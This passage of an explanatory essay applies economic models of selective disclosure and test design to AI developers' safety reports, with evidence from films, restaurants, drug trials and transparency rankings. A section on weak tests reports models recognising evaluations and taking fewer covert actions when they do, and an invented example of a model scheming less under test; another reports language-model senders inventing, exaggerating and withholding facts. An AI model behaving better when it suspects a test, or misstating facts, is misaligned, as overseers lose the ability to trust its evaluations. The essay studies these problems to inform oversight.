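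In one of Gao's examples, the owner of a rain-forecasting program wants to prove that it is good. A good program's results are 60% correct dry forecasts, 20% correct rain forecasts, 10% false alarms and 10% missed rain. A poor program has the same rates of correct rain forecasts and misses, but only 40% correct dry forecasts and 30% false alarms. Suppose the owner of a poor program has 900 results, with 360 correct dry forecasts, 180 correct rain forecasts, 270 false alarms and 90 misses. The owner deletes 60 correct rain forecasts, 210 false alarms and 30 misses. The remaining 600 results have exactly the proportions that a good program would produce.

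The owner can't keep more than 600, because there are no more correct dry forecasts. Correct dry forecasts are 1.5 times as common with a good program as with a poor one, so imitating the good program takes 1.5 times as much data. Gao calls this ratio the distinguishability factor. It depends only on the kind of result that most favours the better program, so adding many other kinds of result to the dataset does not make imitation harder.

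Gao's main result is that senders in this position either publish everything or trim their data to look like the complete data of someone with a better product. Readers expect this, so they consider the amount of data as well as the pattern. In the example, readers start with a 50% belief that the program is good, and think a middling amount of data is more likely than very little or the maximum possible. They then see results that fit a good program perfectly. If the amount of data is more than two thirds of the maximum, they are certain the program is good, because nobody with a poor program could have that many favourable results. At half the maximum, their belief rises only to 57%. Below a third, it falls to 31%, because a small favourable dataset is more likely to have been trimmed from a larger unfavourable one.

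Selective disclosure hurts honest senders who have little data and helps senders who have bad results and plenty of data. By the same logic, a large AI company with a dangerous model could publish the same evidence as a small company with a safe one. Readers couldn't detect this by inspecting the published results, because the trimmed data look natural. They need some idea of how many results there should be, and if they know the exact number, trimming no longer works and they learn the truth. So the number of tests a developer ran can be as important to a reader as the average score.

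Gao assumes datasets so large that chance plays no part, so anyone with data knows the truth. But many safety tests have so few tasks that a developer could benefit from luck as well as from leaving out unfavourable data.

### When selection helps the reader

Selected data can be more informative than random data. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random sample with a sample of the same size containing the highest results from a larger pool. The 2018 working version shows that if the reader knows the size of the pool, selection always helps when random errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and always hurts when they follow an exponential distribution, in which most errors are small but a few are very large.

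Suppose a model's score is its true safety plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of five scores is too high by 1.16 on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.67, because very large errors are rare in a normal distribution. A reader who knows there were five attempts can subtract 1.16 and get a more accurate estimate than one random score would give. The average of all five would be more accurate still, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If the errors are exponential, also with a standard deviation of 1, the best of five has a standard deviation of 1.21, so subtracting its average error gives a less precise estimate than a single random score.

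This benefit doesn't extend to tests that report only a pass or a fail. Di Tillio and colleagues note that errors with only two possible values break the condition under which selection helps. In the earlier calculation, nearly all safe models and most dangerous ones pass at least once in five attempts, so a pass does little to distinguish them. A developer that wants credit for its best attempt should therefore publish the actual score and the number of attempts.

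Readers tend to be worse off when they don't know how many results the developer chose from, although a selected sample can still be better than a random one. Selection can even help readers who don't know it is happening, if they are strongly inclined to reject. It leads them to accept more often, and the benefit of accepting more good products can outweigh the harm of accepting more bad ones. Di Tillio and colleagues add that a reader who could forbid selection may prefer to allow it, because researchers who can pick their best results have more reason to collect data. The case for allowing selection is weaker for AI models, because approving a dangerous model may do far more harm than rejecting a safe one.

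### Choosing the test

A developer can benefit from choosing the tests even if it hides nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender who chooses which test to run and then truthfully shows the result to a rational reader who knows exactly how the test works. In the paper's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then makes guilt exactly 50% likely, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

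A developer that chooses the safety test can get dangerous AI models approved. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a regulator approves a model if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. Without a test, the regulator approves nothing, and with a perfect test it approves half of all models. The test that gets the most models approved passes every safe model and 25% of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 500 safe and 125 dangerous ones pass, so a model that passes is exactly 80% likely to be safe. The regulator therefore approves 62.5% of all models, although only half are safe, and a fifth of those it approves are dangerous.

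This works because the regulator's decision depends only on whether the probability reaches 80%. A pass on a perfect test would raise it to 100%, which is more than the developer needs. The developer can therefore make the test easier until a pass raises the probability only to 80%.

The regulator does no better with the test than it would by rejecting every model. A threshold of 80% means that approving a dangerous model does four times as much harm as approving a safe one does good, so the harm from the 125 dangerous models cancels out the benefit of the 500 safe ones.

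The regulator does better if it can commit to a stricter threshold while the harm stays the same. At a 95% threshold, the developer's best test passes about 5% of dangerous models, and the regulator approves about 53% of all models. The developer still gets more approvals than it would with a perfect test, but far fewer of the approved models are dangerous than under the looser threshold.

Secret reruns help a developer only if the regulator doesn't know about them. With the 20% and 90% pass rates, a model that passes on its only attempt is 82% likely to be safe, which is enough for approval. If the regulator knows the developer could try twice, a model that passes is only 73% likely to be safe, and the regulator refuses. By contrast, a developer that chooses an easy test can tell the regulator everything and still benefit.

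Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't conceal or distort the result and has no private information beforehand. My example also assumes that the developer can set the test's error rates exactly, but real developers have much less control.

### When the reader can ask for another test

Suppose the regulator can follow up a pass with its own test, which safe models pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones 20%. Of the 625 models that passed the developer's test, 450 safe and 25 dangerous ones would also pass the regulator's. A model that passes both is 95% likely to be safe. One that fails the second is only 33% likely to be safe, so the regulator rejects it. The second test thus removes 100 of the 125 dangerous models, but also 50 of the 500 safe ones.

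But a developer that expects the second test has less reason to run a good first one. The regulator's own test is strong enough to justify approval by itself, so the developer can choose a first test that every model passes. The regulator then approves 550 of the 1,000 models, and no other first test would raise that above about 557. Those 550 include 100 dangerous models, compared with 25 when the developer did not expect the second test.

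Lichtig and Mass (2024) study a related problem in *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, where a sender sees which test the reader has chosen and then decides whether to disclose its own evidence. They find that, because the choice of test also affects what the sender discloses, the reader's best test includes randomness, even though the most informative test would not.

A regulator is in a much stronger position if it can require a particular test before it considers approval. The developer would agree even to a perfect test, because being approved half the time is better than never being approved.

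### Easy tests with results the developer can hide

A developer may be able to both choose the test and withhold the result. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, analyse a seller who can do both. In their model, any test may fail to produce a usable result, and buyers learn which test the seller ran only if the seller publishes the result. They conclude that sellers will tend to use simple pass/fail tests that are too easy.

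Buyers' opinion of a silent seller depends only on the results that sellers hide. Replacing a bare "pass" with an exact score doesn't change that opinion or, on average, raise the price of products that pass. Sellers therefore prefer pass/fail tests if they are cheaper or more reliable. They set the pass mark at the point where they would be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet. If safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a quarter of sellers lack a result, that point is 1/3, the same cut-off as in Dye's model. A regulator that wanted buyers' estimates to be as accurate as possible would set the pass mark at about 0.58.

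Some of the findings are more encouraging. Sellers prefer tests that have less random error and are less likely to produce no result. Sellers who privately have good news before testing choose harder tests to distinguish themselves, so the choice of a hard test can itself be evidence that the seller had good news.

### Choosing not to know

A developer can also avoid bad results by not testing, and a law that makes it publish everything it finds can make that more tempting. Matthews and Postlewaite showed this in 1985 for a seller who does not know the quality of a product but can test it for free. The seller tests and discloses everything if disclosure is voluntary, but does not test if disclosure is mandatory, according to the summary in *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020).

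Under voluntary disclosure, buyers know that a seller could test in private and publish only good news, so silence looks bad and unravelling follows. Under mandatory disclosure, silence from a law-abiding seller means there is no result, so buyers assume average quality. A test might raise or lower their opinion but would not improve it on average, so even a small cost or a dislike of risk is enough to deter the seller from testing.

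Whether an AI developer gains from testing depends on what happens without a test. A regulator that starts out 85% sure a model is safe, and requires only 80%, will approve it untested. If the developer had to publish the result of a perfect test, its chance of approval would fall from 100% to 85%. Developers that can release models without anyone's approval are in a similar position. If the regulator's default is to refuse, as in the earlier example, the developer needs a test to have any chance of approval.

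Economists disagree about whether a duty to disclose is worth this loss of testing. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished between information that people can use to create value and mere advance knowledge. In Shavell's model, people gather too much information when disclosure is voluntary, and it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. Buyers may need the right to withhold what they know, since otherwise they might not look for useful information.

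The case for a duty to disclose is less clear for dangerous products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) finds that firms investigate risks more when they can keep bad news to themselves. Consumers then miss some of the bad news but receive more of the good news, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can turn out better overall. This trade-off would disappear if regulators could also dictate what firms test, but they rarely know enough to do that fully. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

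Polinsky and Shavell also find that the two rules are equivalent if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, because consumers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. Full compensation is a reasonable assumption for a faulty bicycle, but an AI company could not compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

Developers often have suspicions about a model before they formally test it, which makes the problem harder. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome when owners know more than buyers before investigating. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information.

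AI developers also test to find faults they need to fix, so a duty to publish results is unlikely to stop testing altogether. Developers would probably be most inclined to skip tests that do little to improve the product but could produce alarming headlines.

### Weak tests without dishonesty

A developer can run a test once, publish everything and still provide little evidence if the test can't tell dangerous models from safe ones. A common cause is poor elicitation, where testers fail to bring out the model's full ability. The result depends partly on the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and on how much computing the model may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that different scaffolds and more effort can substantially change a model's measured ability on the same test. In its experiments, models had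 larger computing budgets and repeated chances to submit an answer, but the paper still describes the results as a conservative lower bound.

Suppose poor elicitation raises a dangerous model's chance of passing from 20% to 60%, because testers often fail to find the dangerous ability. The likelihood ratio of a pass then falls from 4.5 to 1.5. Allowing five secret attempts would reduce it by the same amount, though here nobody has hidden anything. A test that does reveal a dangerous ability remains strong evidence, since a model that has done something once is able to do it.

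Another cause is that models sometimes recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from several developers. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of test recognition in about 16% of a destructive-coding test and 26% of a standard set of programming problems, but in under 1% of real conversations. In another Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts. Counting only what models write may therefore miss much of the recognition, although these figures come from different tests.

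A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a reader only if it changes the model's behaviour. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research provide the most direct evidence that it does. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning.

Other evidence from 2026 points to smaller effects. *SayDo* (2026), a study of the safety of language models in chat and robot control, looked at hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. Models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-exchange tasks and 6% of those where they controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of the others. Yet the study found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.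 The gap could also arise if models are more suspicious of blatantly hazardous tasks, which they would be more likely to refuse anyway. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, but decided that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether recognising a test changes how models behave. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but adding or removing such remarks has at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, whose files anyone can download. Models may still recognise a test after the remarks are removed. The paper also cites evidence that what models learn about tests during training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention being tested.

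As a rough calculation, suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 16% of the time and always passes when it does. Its pass rate rises from 20% to 33%, and after a pass the reader should put the probability that the model is dangerous at 27% instead of 18%. If recognition reduces failures only by the proportion seen in DeepSeek's model, that probability is about 22%. Both cases weaken the evidence modestly, but a model that deliberately hides its aims may be better than most at recognising tests. If it recognised 80% of them and always passed those, the probability of danger after a pass would be 48%, almost what it was before the test.

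Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that you can't tell from an average score whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. In one of their examples, a model behaves well in every test-like setting and badly in every realistic one, while a second model behaves well half the time in both. Averaged over an equal mix of settings, both score 50%. In another invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims that the rate in real use is at most 10%. If the model schemes less when it recognises a test, and this lowers the measured rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%.

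Repeated passes strengthen the evidence of safety only to the extent that each test could have missed a danger for a different reason. If a dangerous model recognises every test in a set by the same clue, ten passes may be little better evidence than one. A single test that lacks that clue and closely resembles real use could provide more evidence than all ten.

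## Do real readers and senders behave as the theory says?

The calculations so far assume that readers notice when information is missing and lower their opinion by the right amount, and that senders expect them to. Economists have tested both assumptions on volunteers in laboratories and on customers in cinemas, shops and restaurants. Senders mostly hide what looks bad, as the theory predicts. But many readers underestimate how bad the missing information is likely to be, and some don't notice that anything is missing.

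### Games with a secret number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) turned the unravelling argument into a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it or stays silent, but cannot show a false one. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess and the sender earns more for a high one, so in theory only senders with a 1 should stay silent.

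In practice, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended on what they thought receivers would guess, and on average they were right. Many receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld, so senders gained by withholding low ones. But when players learned the true number after every round, they moved towards the full disclosure that theory predicts.

Feedback was less effective when senders had to disclose but could make the disclosure hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), 294 people played this version for 30 rounds, with feedback after each. The sender had to report a secret number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could present it as one figure or as a list of up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had a minute to respond. Unravelling should work here too, because a receiver who can't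 be sure of the sum ought to assume that a sender with a good number would have shown it as a single figure.

Senders used five or fewer numbers less than half the time. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% of senders used at least 15 numbers, and when it was 9 or 10, more than 72% used five or fewer. Receivers guessed 1.2 too high on average when the secret number was 1, and 0.9 too high when it was 2. Receivers' errors shrank over the 30 rounds, but senders with low secret numbers kept using many numbers to obscure them and continued to benefit from it.

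Most receivers knew that a long list was bad news. When the researchers asked afterwards for the average secret number behind the longest lists, the typical answer was 2.5, which was too suspicious, since the true average was 3.6. Yet during the game, receivers had guessed 4.2 on average for such lists. Jin and colleagues think overconfidence explains part of the gap, since a third of the players overestimated their score on an adding test. Someone who hurriedly adds up a long list and gets 7 should suspect the sum, because senders with a 7 seldom use long lists. But people trust their own arithmetic. A reader of a 186-page risk report could similarly distrust long documents in general, yet put too much trust in their own reading of the passage in front of them.

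### Evidence that does not come to mind

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) replaced the sender trying to mislead with a computer that followed a fixed rule. The computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the other numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added numbers from the other side only if needed to make up three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before they started.

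In one task, a participant who followed the first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, and numbers below 100 averaged 70, so the best estimate was 110. The 74 participants in this group estimated 119 on average. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers with two 70s written beside them, and their estimates averaged 110. People could do the arithmetic but failed to think of the numbers that weren't on the screen.

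About half of the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to identify their method. Of those, 87% either accounted for the missing numbers correctly or ignored them completely, a split that the averages don't show. Feedback on six earlier tasks did not help. Harder arithmetic made neglect worse, even when the missing numbers were just as easy to work out, apparently because the sums used up people's attention. A short on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut neglect by about half.

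On a scale where 0 means correct reasoning and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers, participants averaged 0.49. If readers of safety reports neglected missing results to the same degree, developers would gain by withholding the worst third of results, as in the earlier example where half of readers don't know that a question exists. If a reminder halved this neglect, developers would gain by withholding only the worst fifth.

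People also neglect selection when they learn from other people's results. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong neglect in an investment game where players could learn from others' outcomes. The neglect was stronger when the others were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so their results look better.

### Films without reviews

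American studios usually show films to critics before they open, but withhold some. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied 1,414 films that opened widely between 2000 and 2009, including 163 that studios had withheld. When critics eventually saw the withheld films, they ranked them about 32 percentile points below the others. If audiences had drawn the right conclusion from the lack of reviews, a withheld film would have earned as much as a reviewed film of the same quality.

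*To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that films withheld from critics before release earned 10–30% more in domestic revenue, and found signs that fans were disappointed. An earlier version of the paper, based on 856 films, found a 15% premium in American cinemas but none in foreign markets or DVD sales. This fits the idea that the premium came from audiences' ignorance, since people can usually read reviews by the time a film reaches those markets.

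The evidence that withholding films from critics caused the extra revenue is weaker than the laboratory evidence. The comparisons control for genre, budget, advertising and critics' ratings, but studios choose which films to withhold, and they may choose the ones whose audience doesn't care about reviews. Brown and colleagues warn against treating the extra revenue as an effect of withholding.

Studios withheld about 6% of films in 2000–2005 and 18% in 2006–2009. The researchers suggest that studios were slow to learn how little audiences punished them for it. A low rate of omission may therefore mean only that senders haven't yet learned how much they can omit without being punished, so an industry's early openness doesn't reliably predict how much it will disclose later.

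### Salad dressing and restaurant kitchens

When a government makes disclosure compulsory, researchers can find out what sellers had been hiding and whether buyers had guessed. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier ones did not, so unravelling had started with the best products but was only partial. After the law, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

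Restaurant hygiene grades are the most famous case, but the evidence for them is shakier. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. They found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reanalysed the health data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found that the fall in admissions could not be credited to the cards. A record salmonella outbreak had hit southern California shortly before the cards appeared, and illness also fell afterwards in neighbouring counties that had changed nothing. There is still a reasonable case that compulsory grades inform customers, but the evidence that they made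 anyone healthier is poor.

In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could choose whether the county posted their inspection grades. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) reports that they agreed after only 58% of inspections. Restaurants with worse grades were generally less willing, as theory predicts, but among those with an A, the cleanest were less willing than those that had barely earned it. The paper suggests that the best restaurants felt no need to prove themselves. An AI developer with a strong reputation might similarly leave out a routine test that everyone expects its model to pass, so the omission can be weaker evidence of a bad result than the same omission by an unknown developer.

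### Drug trials

Unlike these studies, drug trials offer a complete record to compare with the published one. To sell a medicine in the United States, a company must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, regardless of what it later sends to journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the medical literature for each trial.

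| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Never published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found that 94% of trials had positive results, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated it by about a third.

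These counts give a likelihood ratio for omission in real cases. Trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable went unpublished 61% of the time, and positive trials 2.6% of the time, so the first group was 23 times as likely to go unpublished. Positive trials were only about 3 times as likely as the others to be published as positive, because authors had presented 11 of the others as successes. This differs from omission because the article exists but shifts its emphasis to whatever came out well.

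Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, but the ratio of 23 is the same in either case. The readers were doctors with patients to treat, and their expertise did not protect them. Even a doctor who was fully sceptical about any trial they knew was missing had no convenient way of knowing how many were missing.

In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials. The FDA had judged 15 of them positive. Of the other 15, 7 were published accurately, 2 were published as positive and 6 were not published. The share of unfavourable trials published accurately had risen from 3 in 36 for the older drugs to 7 in 15, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had fallen by about half, from 0.10 to 0.05.

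Registration is a likely reason. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not publicly registered before recruiting patients, and a 2007 US law requires companies to register most drug trials and post their results. Readers can use a register to check how many trials there should be and which outcome was chosen in advance as the measure of success. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, around when registration began, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed in those years, including the standard of care that new treatments had to beat, so registration probably does not account for the whole drop.

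A duty to report also needs enforcement. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under US law. Only 41% had posted results within the one-year deadline, and only 64% had posted them at all. The researchers could still identify the late trials because those trials were registered.

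### Correcting for what was not published

Where no complete record exists, statisticians can sometimes estimate the selection rule from the published results alone. Andrews and Kasy (2019) describe two ways of doing this in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*. Both start from the fact that

how often a result appears in print ∝ how often studies produce it × chance that such a result gets published

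where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the selection rule, and the difficulty is to separate it from the term before it.

Replications offer one way to measure selective publication. Suppose researchers repeat a set of published studies and publish every repeat, whatever the result. If the original studies had not been selected for their results, an original and a repeat of the same size would be equally likely to give the higher estimate. If the originals cluster just above the usual threshold for statistical significance while many repeats fall below it, researchers can use the imbalance to estimate how much harder it was to publish a result below the threshold. Using replication projects in experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

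The other method compares many studies of the same question with different margins of error, so it needs no replications. It assumes that the true effects are the same size, on average, in small and large studies. If so, results from small studies should spread more widely around the same average, and a gap in that spread shows where results are missing.

Once readers know the selection rule, they can correct an individual result by finding the true effect that would make it the median *published* estimate. Suppose insignificant results are a thirtieth as likely to appear as significant ones. A published estimate 2.2 standard errors above zero, which is just significant, then corrects to about 0.7 standard errors. An estimate of 4 standard errors hardly changes, because a study with a true effect that large would nearly always have been published without selection. Selection therefore distorts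 results most when they only just pass the threshold, and a reader who knows nothing else about a developer's selection rule should still put more trust in results that pass by a wide margin.

AI safety reports mostly lack the data these methods need. The second method needs dozens of results on one question, each with a margin of error, and safety reports seldom contain more than a few comparable scores. The first is more realistic, but it would require outsiders to rerun a random sample of a developer's published tests and publish every rerun. Even then, it would estimate only how likely some results are to be published relative to others. It could show that passes are ten times as likely to be published as failures, but not how many tests the developer ran, and it would provide no information about a hazard on which no developer publishes any result.

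### Language models as senders and readers

Some recent experiments have replaced the human players with language models. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), five models played job applicants, insurance claimants and car sellers, and five played the people who assess them. The sender had 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and took a small penalty for each one it stated. The receiver could check a few claims and then estimated all the facts, including any the sender had left out.

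The researchers reran one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, under different rules. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender almost stopped inventing and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were still most accurate under that rule. Checking what a sender states is therefore worth doing, even though it shifts the dishonesty to omissions, which nobody can check.

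The models were not very suspicious readers. In the game with 12 facts, they rated omitted facts only slightly lower than they would have before reading anything, and in the game with 24, at least three of the five did not lower their ratings at all. Some leniency was reasonable, because stating a fact cost money and a sender might have stayed silent to save it. Extreme silence did arouse suspicion, since Gemini 3 Flash, which omitted the most facts as a sender, was not very persuasive. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones have surpassed them.

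None of this is evidence about people, because the models had no reputation to lose and no history with one another, and they reason differently from us. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that large models revise their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes unless instructed to imitate human biases. Its courtroom games do not test omission, since the court eventually sees all the evidence. People are likely to give language models long safety reports and ask for a verdict more often, and the experiments above are more relevant to that use. Unless prompted to list what is missing, the model may well judge only what the report includes.

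### From shoppers and students to readers of safety reports

A few specialists, such as the staff of METR, read AI safety reports closely. They have weeks to do it, while a student in the experiments had a minute to add up 20 numbers. They also know which tests to expect, and a list of those tests serves the same purpose as Enke's reminder. They probably neglect known gaps much less than the students did. But most people, including many who make decisions, learn about a report from its summary or from the news, and they are more like the students in Bonn. A developer that cares about general opinion can therefore gain from an omission that no specialist would overlook.

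Expert readers have a different weakness, as the doctors did. They know which tests are standard, but not how many times a developer ran them or what else it tried. Before trials were registered, the medical literature overstated the antidepressants' effect by a third, and it misled doctors who had every reason to care about the trials. AI has no register of tests, and no regulator receives every result as the FDA does, so the antidepressant trials are the nearest precedent. The ratio of 23 can't be applied to AI, because it comes from one industry with one kind of trial, and nobody has the complete AI record needed to calculate another. But selection on this scale still went on for years in a field full of competent, suspicious people, and the same could happen in AI.

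The largest difference may be feedback. Receivers in the simplest game learned to distrust silence because they found out, round after round, what it had hidden, but readers of safety reports seldom do. A withheld test result may never emerge, and a model that was more dangerous than its report implied may still do no harm, through luck or because nobody tried to misuse it. Each reader has only a handful of cases to learn from like Anthropic's fourth break-in, which came to light within weeks. High stakes don't make up for this, because they give readers a reason to think harder but no more information about past omissions.

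Readers of safety reports have one advantage over the players in these games because they can track each developer's reputation. The researchers paired players anonymously and reshuffled them every round so that nobody could build one. A handful of AI developers, however, publish repeatedly to much the same readers. When a withheld result surfaces, those readers know which developer withheld it and can trust that developer's next report less.

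## What do AI developers report, and what do they leave out?

How much an omission matters depends on whether the missing test is routine, so a reader needs to know what each company and its rivals normally disclose. Two organisations regularly score disclosure across the whole industry, and other researchers have examined individual reports line by line.

### Two industry rankings

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about how they built their main model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored in between, averaging 36.

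Part of the fall since 2024 comes from changes in method. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added several companies for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Every company scored in 2024 sent in a report on its own practices. In 2025 six did not, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves. But some companies also became less open. Among those that sent in reports both years, Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, while Google lost 6 and Amazon lost 2. The new indicators alone are unlikely to explain why Meta's score fell so much more. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025.

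Much of this index has little to do with danger. IBM's score of 95 reflects how openly it describes its models, but a well-documented model can still be unsafe. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations but don't describe their methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

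For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
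| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | No |

The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the panel more to credit, and it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Other indicators include a company's stance on AI regulation and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a B+ for information sharing only partly measures what a company reveals about its models. Secrecy can also lower the risk assessment grade, because a panel that works mainly from public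 material can't tell a test the company never ran from one it never published. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of an A and a D.

Both rankings place xAI and Mistral near the bottom, but Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index and fell in the one by Wan and colleagues. Both results can be right, because Wan and colleagues scored what Meta disclosed about Llama 4, a model from 2025, while the institute gave Meta credit for a more detailed safety framework.

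### Company habits

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety keywords in the model cards of open-weight models. The count depended mostly on the developer, and a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as data governance and labour, and found no evidence for 55% of the items. Scores varied mainly by model family, and whether a model was specialised for coding made little difference.

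*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covered 30 AI agents, which are products that let a model use tools and act on its own. Only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent for which the researchers found information on all eight safety topics. For the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus, they found information on just one. An agent with tools can do things the underlying model can't do alone, so a card for the model can't replace one for the agent.

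If what a developer discloses depends largely on its habits, the best way to judge an omission in a new card is to compare the card with the developer's earlier ones. But these studies mostly record whether a topic appears, and a card can mention biological weapons many times without giving readers enough detail to judge even one test.

### What a reader needs to know about a test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 criteria for what a report should include. Later that year, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied these criteria to three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its examples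 show how much a missing detail can matter.

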